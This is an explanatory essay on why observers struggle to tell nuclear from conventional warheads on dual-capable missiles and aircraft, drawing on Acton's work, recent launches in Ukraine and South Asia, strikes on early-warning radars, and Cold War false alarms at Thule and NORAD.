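In peacetime an observer can usually assume that no nuclear warhead is on board. The United States stopped flying combat aircraft with live nuclear weapons in 1968, except in a crisis or war. Russia said in 2015 that all its non-strategic warheads (those for shorter-range weapons) were in central storage. In December 2024 President Vladimir Putin caused some uncertainty by calling for non-strategic nuclear forces to stay on "constant alert", but he may have meant the launchers and not the warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, have seen no sign that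 crews normally keep warheads on the launchers. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 Chinese warheads might have been on missiles in January 2026.

A crisis would remove most of this reassurance. American and Russian forces do not group dual-capable weapons by role, so an aircraft with a nuclear bomb could operate beside an identical one with conventional bombs. The surest way to tell them apart would be to track each one from the time it was loaded. That would be very difficult during a war, when each side would be hiding its launchers and perhaps attacking the other's satellites.

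China's separate nuclear and conventional brigades make the task easier, as long as their missiles stay apart. To estimate how far the missiles might travel, Acton used the 1991 START treaty's limit of 125,000 square kilometres for each deployment area of Soviet mobile intercontinental missiles. A circle of that size has a radius of about 200 km, so launchers from two garrisons less than 400 km apart could mingle. In 2020, only one pair of brigades seemed to be that close while possibly operating nuclear and conventional versions of the same missile. But Chinese missiles travel much farther for exercises, and a 2004 Chinese military textbook discusses moving conventional missiles between theatres during a war.

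Knowing which brigade operates a missile is also weaker evidence of its warhead type when the missile is a DF-26. In 2020, Acton could not tell whether China would assign the DF-26 to separate nuclear and conventional brigades or give one brigade both roles. By 2026, every brigade thought to operate it seemed to have a nuclear role, though not every missile necessarily had a nuclear warhead available. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 775 land-based launchers able to fire nuclear missiles, of which 475 are for missiles that can reach the continental United States. The other 300 or so are for regional missiles, with roughly 100 nuclear warheads between them.

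On those figures, no more than about a third of the regional launchers could fire a nuclear missile in a first salvo. The nuclear share of all launches would be lower if crews reloaded with conventional missiles. This is a useful starting estimate, but it is rough because the number of warheads is uncertain and China would not choose missiles at random. The nuclear share might be close to zero in the opening days of a conventional war, but it could be much higher if China were losing badly.

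### Why states keep them

The most obvious reason to build a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead is cost. Acton argues that one such missile is far cheaper to design, operate and maintain than two with the same range. A single weapon is also more flexible. He describes the appeal of the DF-26 as "change the warhead, not the missile", and French experts value the Rafale for the same versatility.

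The doubt may also help China deter an attack. If American commanders fear that striking China's conventional missiles would destroy nuclear ones too, they may leave both alone. The economist Thomas Schelling called this sort of deterrent a "threat that leaves something to chance". The danger of nuclear war can restrain both sides even if neither has decided to start one.

Whether China wants this effect is unclear. Chinese experts generally deny it, and a government trying to confuse its enemy would be unlikely to use separate brigades. Two Chinese scholars, Li Bin and Tong Zhao, think China did not set out to mix its forces but has found the result useful and is now reluctant to undo it. The growth of the DF-26 force since then fits their account, though it would also make sense if China only wanted to save money.

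North Korea has a different incentive to leave the warhead in doubt. It has many regional missiles but probably only enough nuclear material to arm a few of them, according to a note in the Carnegie Endowment edition of Acton's study. An attacker who cannot tell which missiles are nuclear has to find and destroy them all. North Korea may have created this ambiguity deliberately, or it may benefit from it by accident.

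The risk of escalation is easy to neglect when weighed against these benefits, because it is invisible in peacetime and hard to express in monetary terms. Acton adds that the officials in Washington who worry about it usually have less influence over what the military buys than those who want a new weapon. The vote against the conventional Trident was a rare exception.

### Russia's dual-capable missiles in Ukraine

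Since 2022 Russia has fired dual-capable missiles in combat on a large scale. Kristensen and colleagues list Iskander and Kinzhal ballistic missiles and Kalibr, Kh-22 and Kh-101 cruise missiles among those that have struck Ukraine. The Kh-101 has a nuclear twin, the Kh-102. Early in 2026, photographs of debris confirmed that Russia had also fired the 9M729. The United States had accused Russia of developing that missile in breach of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, and the dispute helped end the treaty.

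British military intelligence reported that Russia had removed the nuclear warheads from old Kh-55 cruise missiles and fired the missiles at Ukraine. An analyst or program that correctly identified a Kh-55 but assumed it carried its usual warhead would have wrongly classified it as nuclear.

None of these firings led anyone to use nuclear weapons. They show that governments can watch dual-capable missiles in flight for years without treating them as nuclear attacks, at least in a war that has been conventional throughout. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to use in response to a mistaken warning. The United States has nuclear weapons and early-warning satellites, but the missiles were not heading towards it or its allies. The war in Ukraine is therefore little guide to how NATO would judge a Russian Iskander flying towards a NATO air base that stores nuclear bombs.

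The same record would make poor training data because it contains no nuclear examples. A program trained only on these launches could score perfectly by calling every Russian missile conventional.

### The Oreshnik

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Pivdenmash aerospace plant in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It reportedly flew from the Kapustin Yar test range in south-western Russia at up to 13,000 km/h. Ukrainian authorities said it carried six warheads, each with six smaller parts inside, and that none contained explosives, according to TWZ's *Russia's Oreshnik Intermediate-Range Ballistic Missile Used In Large-Scale Attack On Ukraine* (2026).

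Ukraine first said that Russia had fired an intercontinental missile. The Pentagon called it an experimental intermediate-range missile based on the RS-26, which FDD's Long War Journal (2026) describes as an intercontinental missile. The mistake was therefore understandable, especially since Russia had never used this missile in combat before. The multiple warheads were no reason for reassurance either, since missiles that release several warheads on separate paths have mostly been nuclear weapons. Janes reported that Russia also used the Kinzhal and the Kh-101 in that day's attack.

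Washington had better information than its sensors could provide. Semafor's *Russia informed US of incoming ballistic missile attack on Ukraine* reported that American officials had told Ukraine and other allies in the preceding days that Russia might use an experimental missile. Russia then gave notice shortly before the launch. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch* that the notice came 30 minutes beforehand. He said that Russia had no duty to give it because the missile was not intercontinental, and that Russia's nuclear risk reduction centre had sent the message automatically.

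Later that day, Pentagon spokeswoman Sabrina Singh said that neither country had been seen to change its nuclear posture, according to TASS. She declined to say what kind of warheads the missile had carried. The calm response is good evidence that advance notice and intelligence can make a launch less alarming, but much weaker evidence about a launch that comes without either.

Russia has used the missile at least twice more, in the Lviv region on 9 January 2026 and at Bila Tserkva, near Kyiv, on 24 May. Meduza's *Russia hits gas field near Lviv in suspected Oreshnik ballistic missile strike* (2026) reported that, before the January strike, the American embassy warned of a "potentially significant air attack" in the coming days. It was unclear whether Russia had also notified Washington. The count was still three on 11 September, when Mukhina's *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads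 at Ukraine three times* (2026) reported a Russian lawmaker's threat of a fourth strike.

Russia may have used such an expensive missile partly because it could carry a nuclear warhead. A commentator quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia carries out massive attack on Kyiv region, including Oreshnik missile strike* (2026) thought that with a conventional payload it was no more dangerous than two Iskander-Ms. DW reported that after the May strike the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, accused Russia of "reckless nuclear-brinkmanship". If both are right, Russia gains more from the fear of a nuclear warhead than from the missile's conventional payload. Russia may also have wanted to test the missile in combat.

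### BrahMos over Pakistan

India and Pakistan offer a closer test because both have nuclear weapons. The BrahMos, a cruise missile India developed with Russia, flies at almost three times the speed of sound. India has not officially given it a nuclear role, and Acton cites a US National Air and Space Intelligence Center assessment that it is conventional only. Some writers, however, have described it as nuclear-capable.

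On 9 March 2022 an Indian crew fired a missile by accident. It took off from near Sirsa in northern India, turned towards Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu, where it damaged property but killed nobody. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile at about 40,000 feet for its whole flight of nearly seven minutes, more than half of them inside Pakistan. The missile carried no live warhead. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. That August it dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

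Pakistan's military said that the missile had first headed for an Indian firing range, so an early prediction of its target would have been wrong. Pakistan held its fire, which is encouraging, but this was a single missile in peacetime that hit nothing of military value, and Pakistani officers had good reason to suspect a mistake.

Perry World House (2026) describes the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan as a rare conventional fight between nuclear powers. It lasted only days but included Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. On 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in a television interview that July that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the BrahMos missile flying towards Nur Khan carried a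 nuclear warhead. He warned that a misjudgement could have started a nuclear war.

Sanaullah is a politician, and Pakistan had an interest in stressing how dangerous India's attack had been. But his figure is plausible if the missile flew low, because the Earth's curvature hides low objects from distant radars. A radar 20 metres above flat ground can see a missile at 50 metres from about 47 km away, and a BrahMos at full speed would cover that distance in roughly 50 seconds. At the height of the 2022 flight, the same radar could in principle have seen it from more than 400 km. Other radars along the route might have given more warning in 2025, so this shows only that a radar near the target could plausibly have given about half a minute's warning.

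Those seconds were less clearly a deadline for nuclear war. Acton wrote in 2020 that only the United States and Russia had the equipment and procedures for launch on warning. If Pakistan still lacked them in 2025, the conventional explosion would probably have corrected a false positive when the missile hit. The danger would have been greater if the strike had cut off the nuclear headquarters, because Pakistan's leaders might then not have received reports of what had exploded.

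## How could a wrong or missing answer lead to nuclear war?

The half-minute at Nur Khan fits the usual picture of the danger, in which someone guesses wrong about the warhead on an incoming missile and a nuclear reply follows. Several scholars worry more about slower routes that can begin weeks before a launch and don't require any leader to want a nuclear war. They call the result inadvertent escalation, which means that someone's action escalates a conflict without their intending or foreseeing it.

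### Conventional attacks that threaten nuclear forces

Barry Posen, an American political scientist, developed the argument in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), which looked at NATO's northern flank. In a conventional war, NATO's navies would have hunted Soviet submarines in northern waters to protect ships crossing the Atlantic. Some submarines there carried long-range nuclear missiles, and a crew chasing a sonar contact might not have known whether it had found one of these. Soviet leaders would have lost part of their nuclear force without knowing whether NATO intended this. They might then have threatened to use nuclear weapons, or used some while they still could.

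Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) extended the argument to land and air war. An air campaign usually starts with attacks on radars and command posts, which the enemy may also need to detect a nuclear attack. Posen called escalation of this kind a "natural accompaniment" of conventional fighting, and it can happen without anyone disobeying orders or misreading a screen. The argument is weakest at its last step, from fearing the loss of nuclear weapons to using them, because a leader may also fear what would happen if he used them.

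States have since entangled their nuclear and conventional forces further by mixing their weapons, bases, sensors and command systems. In *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (2018), Acton, Li and Zhao argued that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan conventional attacks on entangled targets because those targets matter in a conventional war.

One danger is crisis instability, in which a state fears losing its nuclear forces and prepares to use them. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might destroy some of these radars to protect its satellites. Russia could mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces and send its mobile missiles out of their garrisons. American analysts could then mistake that move for preparation to strike first. If the United States attacked Russia's warning satellites, Moscow might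 also start preparing its intercontinental missiles for launch, so that it could fire them very quickly if its radars detected an attack or were destroyed. Moscow would then treat a missing answer from the radars almost as seriously as a warning of attack.

Doubt about warheads could also lead to nuclear war if the United States bombed Chinese nuclear missiles that it had mistaken for conventional ones. Identifying the missiles correctly might not remove the risk. The Luxembourg Forum's *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation* notes that in 2019 the Pentagon acknowledged for the first time that attacks on command centres for China's conventional missiles could also damage its nuclear command system.

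The United States is less worried about losing its nuclear forces, but it could still misread an attack on its sensors, which Acton and colleagues call "misinterpreted warning". In their hypothetical example, China attacks American warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past regional defences. The same satellites watch for nuclear attacks on the American homeland, so Washington might conclude that one was coming.

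Even if Washington drew no such conclusion, it might worry that its "damage-limitation window" was closing. American strategy includes plans to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before they can be fired, which means finding mobile missiles quickly, and each lost satellite makes this harder. American leaders might therefore feel that they had to act now or give up the chance. They could attack anti-satellite weapons deep inside enemy territory or threaten to use nuclear weapons. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States threatened a nuclear response to attacks on its command and warning systems.

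Each of these scenarios is a series of steps that might happen, and nobody has good estimates of how likely each step is. A long series of plausible steps can still be improbable. But the steps are not independent, because a leader who misreads one attack will probably interpret the next one the same way.

### Before launch and after it

In his 2020 study, Acton sorted mistakes about warheads by their direction and their timing.

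| | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Observers overestimate the enemy's readiness to use nuclear weapons, or underestimate its conventional strength | Observers underestimate the enemy's readiness to use nuclear weapons, or the risk of attacking it conventionally |
| After launch | Observers wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack has begun | Little extra risk of escalation |

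Most of the debate has been about false positives after launch. Acton thinks mistakes before launch are more dangerous, partly because they can last for weeks. Leaders facing a missile in flight can do little except wait or fire nuclear weapons, and they would probably wait. With more time, they can raise alert levels, issue threats or bomb the launchers. These steps are less extreme, so leaders are more likely to take them.

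But more time also gives people a chance to correct a mistake. In 1978, the United States could not tell from reconnaissance flights whether Cuba's new Soviet MiG-23s were an export model used only for conventional missions or a version with a nuclear role. The differences included engine parts that did not show up in aerial photographs. The question reached a committee that included the defense secretary, and the secretary of state raised it with the Soviet ambassador. In February 1979, a Cuban military magazine printed good photographs of the aircraft, probably on Soviet instructions, and the CIA identified them as the conventional model. Settling the question took about three months, and Acton warns that in a war people might have only hours or days.

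He also argues that mistakes before launch matter in more countries, because any nuclear-armed state could misread an aircraft near its border, while only a state that can launch on warning could act on a mistake about a missile in flight. This difference has shrunk as China has built up its own early-warning system.

His remaining reason is that false negatives are dangerous only before launch. Acton argues that once someone has launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state, further escalation is likely whatever the target believes during the missile's flight. Mistaking the missile for a conventional one could even help, because a leader who makes that mistake has no reason to launch on warning.

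That argument is fairly convincing for the United States, whose submarines at sea would survive. It is less convincing for a country with a few exposed nuclear weapons, which might lose them while its leaders waited. An enemy who expected this might be more tempted to strike first, perhaps by hiding nuclear missiles in a conventional salvo. A false negative could also cause false positives later, since a country just hit by an unexpected nuclear warhead would probably assume that every missile that followed was nuclear.

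A wrong answer can also do harm without causing escalation. Acton cites one probable historical case of confusion after launch, the bombing of Hiroshima, in which the Japanese presumably mistook a nuclear-armed B-29 for a conventional bomber. Japan had no nuclear weapons, so the mistake could not cause nuclear escalation, but a correct warning might have sent more people to shelter.

### What happened in 1948, 1962 and 1973

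The United States announced its B-29 deployment to Europe on 15 July 1948, three weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, but American officials wanted Moscow to think that they could, so the false positive was deliberate. The main risk was that Soviet leaders would discover the deception and decide that the whole threat was a bluff. The episode is a better example of a government producing misleading evidence about its own weapons than of inadvertent escalation.

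Cuba in 1962 is a clearer case of an honest mistake. The Soviet Union had sent two kinds of coastal cruise missile, one conventional and one nuclear, with nearly identical airframes. American U-2 aircraft photographed the conventional kind at four sites. The nuclear ones were still in crates, and analysts assumed they were conventional too. Acton calls this extrapolation and thinks it is hard to avoid when intelligence is incomplete. Once analysts have settled on an answer, they also tend to interpret new evidence as fitting it.

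The mistake could have mattered a great deal if the United States had invaded. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought that large air strikes were "almost certain to lead to an invasion". President Kennedy and his advisers probably knew that Soviet troops also had nuclear-armed Luna rockets with a very short range, so they presumably expected that an invasion might meet nuclear weapons. But they did not know that some of the coastal cruise missiles were nuclear too, and those could hit American ships at sea and the naval base at Guantánamo Bay. The cruise missiles made it less likely that a nuclear exchange would stay on Cuban soil, where it might have been contained. If any nuclear use would have led to general war, the mistake made little difference.

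Near the end of the Yom Kippur War in 1973, an American detector picked up radiation that seemed to come from a Soviet freighter, the *Mezhdurechensk*, and analysts mistakenly concluded that it was taking nuclear warheads to Egypt. On 24 October the United States put its nuclear forces on alert to deter Moscow from sending troops to Egypt, but Defense Secretary James Schlesinger said two days later that other military intelligence had also played a part. Acton thinks he almost certainly meant the supposed warheads.

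The CIA told President Nixon on 26 October that the ship was "probably" carrying warheads. By 30 October, it said only that this was possible. Tests later showed that the detector often registered radiation that was not there, and no Soviet or Russian source has ever confirmed the shipment. The Soviet Union may have responded to the alert with a preliminary order to some of its rocket forces. The United States might well have gone on alert without the detector's readings, since it was also worried about Soviet troops. Still, a false positive contributed to a nuclear alert, and both sides could have taken further steps before anyone discovered the mistake.

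Acton found that the Soviet Union probably also responded in kind, or prepared to, when American forces went on alert in 1960 and 1962. The weapons in these cases were nuclear, but a government that mistook conventional weapons for nuclear ones would react in the same way, because it would not know it was wrong. None of these episodes led to nuclear use, so they are better evidence that an alert in one country prompts an alert in another than that alerts lead to war.

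A false negative can hide a threat that the other side meant to be seen. During the Berlin crisis of 1958–1959, the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles to East Germany, apparently to put pressure on Washington, but President Eisenhower probably never knew. A government whose threat goes unnoticed may think it has been ignored and do something more drastic. Doubt about warheads adds to this problem, since the threatened government may detect the aircraft or missiles but assume they are conventionally armed.

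### Why leaders assume the worst

Leaders who assume the worst when analysts cannot decide are acting partly from military prudence. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the weapon is nuclear. Assuming that it is nuclear makes sense if:

*p* × cost of missing a nuclear weapon > (1 − *p*) × cost of wrongly assuming one

If leaders think that missing a nuclear warhead would be nine times as bad as wrongly assuming one, they should assume that a warhead is nuclear whenever *p*, the probability that it is nuclear, is above 10%.

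Acton also points out that people give more weight to possible bad outcomes than a calculation of this kind would justify, and that they dislike answers that come as probabilities. Analysts may play down their doubts because they expect doubt to be unwelcome.

During the Cuban crisis, American intelligence never detected nuclear warheads on the island, but knew it could easily have missed them. Kennedy's advisers assumed that the ballistic missiles had warheads, which was reasonable because those missiles were of little use without them. McNamara applied the same reasoning to the Soviet aircraft, including MiG-21 fighters that analysts were not sure had a nuclear role. Kennedy disagreed about the MiGs, asking why the Soviets would "permit nuclear war to begin under that sort of half-assed way". The assumption was right for the IL-28 bombers but wrong for the MiG-21s.

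The harm from each kind of error, which the formula weighs, depends on the decision being made. A commander who assumes that some missiles are nuclear may cautiously leave them alone. In Cuba the assumption had the opposite effect. McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that there was little point in bombing the missiles and leaving aircraft that could do similar damage, so assuming the worst led them towards a larger attack. For a president deciding whether to launch on warning, wrongly assuming a nuclear attack would mean nuclear war, and no simple ratio of nine to one would apply.

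Acton thinks that uncertainty would be safer than a confident mistake. Leaders who know they can't tell what a missile carries have not misunderstood the situation, and they may hesitate to attack the missile. Some experiments suggest that people avoid gambles when they don't know the odds, although the results are mixed. However, leaders rarely stay uncertain for long.

### Would anyone answer a few missiles with nuclear weapons?

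The dispute about false positives after launch is mostly about what a country would lose by waiting. Optimists argue that Russia could let a few missiles land, find out what had exploded and then decide. Acton adds that responding in time would be technically difficult anyway. Pessimists doubt that Russian leaders would know that only a few missiles were coming. The first missiles might be aimed at radars and command posts to prevent a response to a larger attack behind them. Pessimists also argue that even a small chance of nuclear war is unacceptable.

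The plan for a conventional Trident brought this dispute to Congress. The Pentagon wanted to put conventional warheads on two of the missiles aboard each of 12 submarines and keep nuclear warheads on the rest. A Russian observer would have seen the same type of missile leave the same type of submarine whichever warhead it carried. In May 2006, President Putin warned that such a launch could provoke a full-scale nuclear counterattack. Supporters replied that the United States could notify Russia beforehand and that one or two missiles would not look like an attempt to disarm it. This seems right in peacetime, with notice, but it would be less reassuring during a war with Russia, when notice would also give away the attack.

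The Long-Range Standoff weapon, a new American air-launched cruise missile, is nuclear, but critics fear it would make Russia more likely to mistake a conventional cruise missile for a nuclear one. In 2015 the former defense secretary William Perry and Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, called for its cancellation partly for this reason. Defenders pointed out that American bombers had carried both nuclear and conventional cruise missiles for decades and had fired conventional ones in several wars without causing a nuclear response. But those missiles were aimed at countries such as Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, so their use provides little evidence of what would happen if bombers fired them at Russia.

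Official Russian texts support the pessimists, although Russia might act differently in practice. The nuclear deterrence policy that Putin signed in June 2020 lists reliable information about ballistic missiles launched at Russia or its allies among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. It does not specify the number of missiles or the type of warhead. That August, two Russian General Staff officers, Andrei Sterlin and Aleksandr Khryapin, wrote in the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that Russia would treat any ballistic missile flying towards it as nuclear, because it could not determine the warhead type in flight.

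The November 2024 version keeps the condition about ballistic missiles and broadens the one about air attack. The air attack condition now covers reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the Russian border. The number of weapons matters here because the launch must be a mass one, but the text does not define "mass" or require any of the weapons to be nuclear.

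Russia's behaviour has been more restrained. On 19 November 2024, the day Putin signed the new version, Ukraine fired American-made ballistic missiles into Russia's Bryansk region. This met the condition as literally written. Russia's most visible response was the non-nuclear Oreshnik strike two days later. The texts set out when Russia may use nuclear weapons but do not oblige it to. Their vagueness may also be meant to frighten other governments. However, Moscow had good reason to think that missiles launched from Ukraine were conventional, and it might judge similar missiles from an American submarine differently.

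A target that cannot tell what kind of warhead is coming has reason to worry, but no better reason to fire than to wait, unless waiting would leave it unable to respond. The Chinese expert who feared that doubt about Tomahawk warheads might push states towards first use of nuclear weapons did not explain why doubt would favour firing over waiting.

### How far the argument applies to China

China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese analysts mostly trust this promise, while foreign officials are more sceptical. In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined how an American conventional campaign would affect China's nuclear forces. She concluded that the threat to them would be large but not total. She thought Chinese leaders' beliefs about American intentions once a war had begun mattered more. If they believed the United States was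 preparing to disarm them, limited nuclear use might seem the least bad option.

Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel's *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019) is more reassuring about Chinese thinking. In Chinese writings and interviews with Chinese experts, they found widespread doubt that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had started, which gives Chinese leaders a strong reason not to start one. At the time, China also lacked clear plans for limited nuclear use. But Cunningham and Fravel worried that Chinese experts were so sure a conventional war would stay conventional that they might overlook the ways it could escalate. Acton and colleagues make a similar point about China and Russia. Leaders who think inadvertent escalation is unlikely take fewer precautions in peacetime, and in a war they are quicker to see an ambiguous attack as deliberate.

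In *Are They Reading Schelling in Beijing?*, David Logan looked separately at where China's nuclear and conventional missile forces were based, how they operated and what equipment they shared. He found them less entangled than general warnings suggested, so a strike on a Chinese missile base would not necessarily endanger the nuclear force.

The spread of the DF-26 has since made it harder to avoid hitting nuclear missiles when attacking conventional ones. But China now has several hundred launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States, so accidentally losing a few regional missiles would threaten its ability to retaliate much less. This should weaken the pressure Posen describes to use nuclear weapons before losing them, provided Chinese leaders believe the attacks will stop there.

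### Attacks on warning radars since 2024

On 22 May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked the Russian early-warning radar site at Armavir, east of Crimea. Satellite images showed damage to at least one of its two radars. TWZ's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* described the attack as apparently the first of its kind. Soon afterwards, a second operation targeted a radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan, but did not visibly damage it. Defence Blog's *Ukrainian drones attack Russian radar for detection of ballistic missiles* describes two more attacks, on Konteiner, a radar at Kovylkino that can detect targets beyond the horizon.

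These strikes closely resemble the situation Acton and colleagues had described six years earlier. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that a Ukrainian intelligence source said the radars monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. But Acton calculated that Armavir could help detect ballistic missiles only in a narrow sector that included Crimea, and could detect drones and aircraft only in unlikely circumstances. He thought Orsk was even less likely to be useful against Ukraine, since it faces Kazakhstan. Russian officers might therefore have wondered whether the real purpose of the strikes was to weaken their nuclear warning. American officials were worried enough to raise the matter with Ukraine.

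Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, threatened an "asymmetrical response" and blamed the United States for failing to prevent the attacks. No nuclear escalation followed. Acton had told Angry Planet's *Nuclear Warning Signs in Russia’s War on Ukraine* that the strike "probably won't induce a nuclear war", although he considered it a bad idea.

In June 2025, Ukraine went further with Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian air bases. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted at least seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, several Tu-22M3s and at least one A-50 radar aircraft among the losses. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, the attack met a condition in Russia's nuclear doctrine that covers attacks on important sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Even so, Russia showed no public sign of having changed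 its nuclear posture. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war, because Russian doctrine is aimed mainly at the United States.

Attacks on radars continued in November 2026, when Ukraine struck an MRIK-VKO radar in Russia's Smolensk region. Militarnyi's *Russians Turned MRIK-VKO Radar Station Toward Ukraine Before DIU Strike* (2026) reported that Russian troops had turned the radar towards Ukraine to detect ballistic missiles. This gave Ukraine a clear conventional reason to attack it, so Moscow had less reason to suspect a nuclear motive.

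Iran made similar attacks on American-made radars in the war that began with American and Israeli air strikes on it in February 2026. On the first day of the war, it damaged the AN/FPS-132 in Qatar, a huge fixed radar related to the ones that watch for nuclear attacks on the United States. Army Recognition reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed the radar, while Qatari ministries confirmed only that a drone had targeted an early-warning radar. Photographs that The Aviationist (2026) discussed in April suggested more damage than satellite images had shown. Iran also appears to have destroyed an AN/TPY-2, a mobile missile-defence radar, in Jordan.

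*Iran's Asymmetric Counterair Campaign* (Bremer and Grieco, 2026) treats these attacks as part of an effort to weaken American air power. Iran also hit refuelling aircraft, satellite terminals and an airborne command post. As Posen would have expected, a country fighting a conventional war attacked radars because they were useful to its enemy. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* adds that losing such radars leaves fewer ways to check whether a reported missile is real, when leaders may already have very little time.

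None of these attacks led to nuclear use, which is evidence against any claim that striking a warning radar is likely to start a nuclear war. It is much weaker evidence against the more careful versions of the theory. If eight such attacks had each carried a 5% chance of nuclear use, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance that none led to it.

The attacks also gave little cause to fear that a nuclear strike would follow the loss of a sensor, and in the theory, misinterpreted warning depends on that fear. Ukraine and Iran have no nuclear weapons, so Moscow would have had to believe that the United States was about to exploit the gap at Armavir, and Washington would have had to suspect Russia or China of doing so in the Gulf. Neither government had much reason to, and both still had other sensors.

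The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came closer to the theory's conditions, because both countries have nuclear weapons and India struck near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters. It ended within days without nuclear use, which is some evidence of restraint under real pressure. But the fighting was too short to show what either government would have done if it had started losing its nuclear forces.

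## What did past false alarms get wrong, and what stopped them?

No false alarm has led a government to launch nuclear weapons, but several have sent crews to their bombers. Five are well known: a radar alarm at Thule in Greenland in 1960, two computer faults at NORAD in 1979 and 1980, a Soviet satellite alarm in 1983, and a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. In the first four, the reported missiles did not exist. In 1995 Russian radars detected a real rocket and officers had to work out what kind it was, so this case comes closest to warhead ambiguity.

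### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule picked up strong echoes from the moon, which was rising over Norway. The radar was part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which the United States was building to watch for missiles coming over the Arctic. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, while one from a missile a few thousand kilometres away takes a few hundredths of a second. The computer treated the late echoes as reflections from much nearer objects, and NORAD received a report of a missile attack.

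Officers there had a political reason to doubt the warning, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents on false warnings, gives no exact timing but notes that staff quickly recognised the report as false. The radar had worked properly and the echoes were real, but the computer misinterpreted them.

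### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Technicians had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation had reached the live display. Many accounts blame someone who loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls that a distortion, because nobody established how the data got there. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated". NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds.

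Someone had designed the attack to look convincing. Colonel William Odom told his superior, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, by phone that about 250 missiles were coming, then called again to say there were 2,200. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, who worked for Brzezinski, Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

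Officers at the Strategic Air Command and Pentagon command posts had become suspicious sooner. They noticed contradictions within a minute, according to an explanation Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars that should have tracked them were working normally and had detected none. The infrared satellites had not detected any launches either. Brown wrote that officers reached a firm conclusion in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD assessed that no attack was under way eight minutes after the test data appeared.

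By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered the nuclear forces to a higher alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, so his account is probably more reliable.

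### The faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the missile counts would go. On 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 a.m., a failing chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

The display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines towards the United States, then a larger number 18 seconds later. These details come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate review based on briefings and interviews. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the larger number as 200. In less than two minutes, Strategic Air Command had ordered its bomber crews to start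 their engines. A few minutes later, its screen showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's screen, clear until then, began to show 200 and then 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

Officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers jumped about in a way no real attack would produce, and the screens at different command posts showed different attacks. NORAD's own screen never showed the false numbers because its data came by another route, but NORAD had no way to see what it was sending to everyone else.

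It took about another twenty minutes to end the alert. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone agreed there was no attack. Under standing procedures, that call also triggered the launch of the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert a minute later.

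Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack warning recurred. The software they had added to catch it did not work in time, and bomber crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

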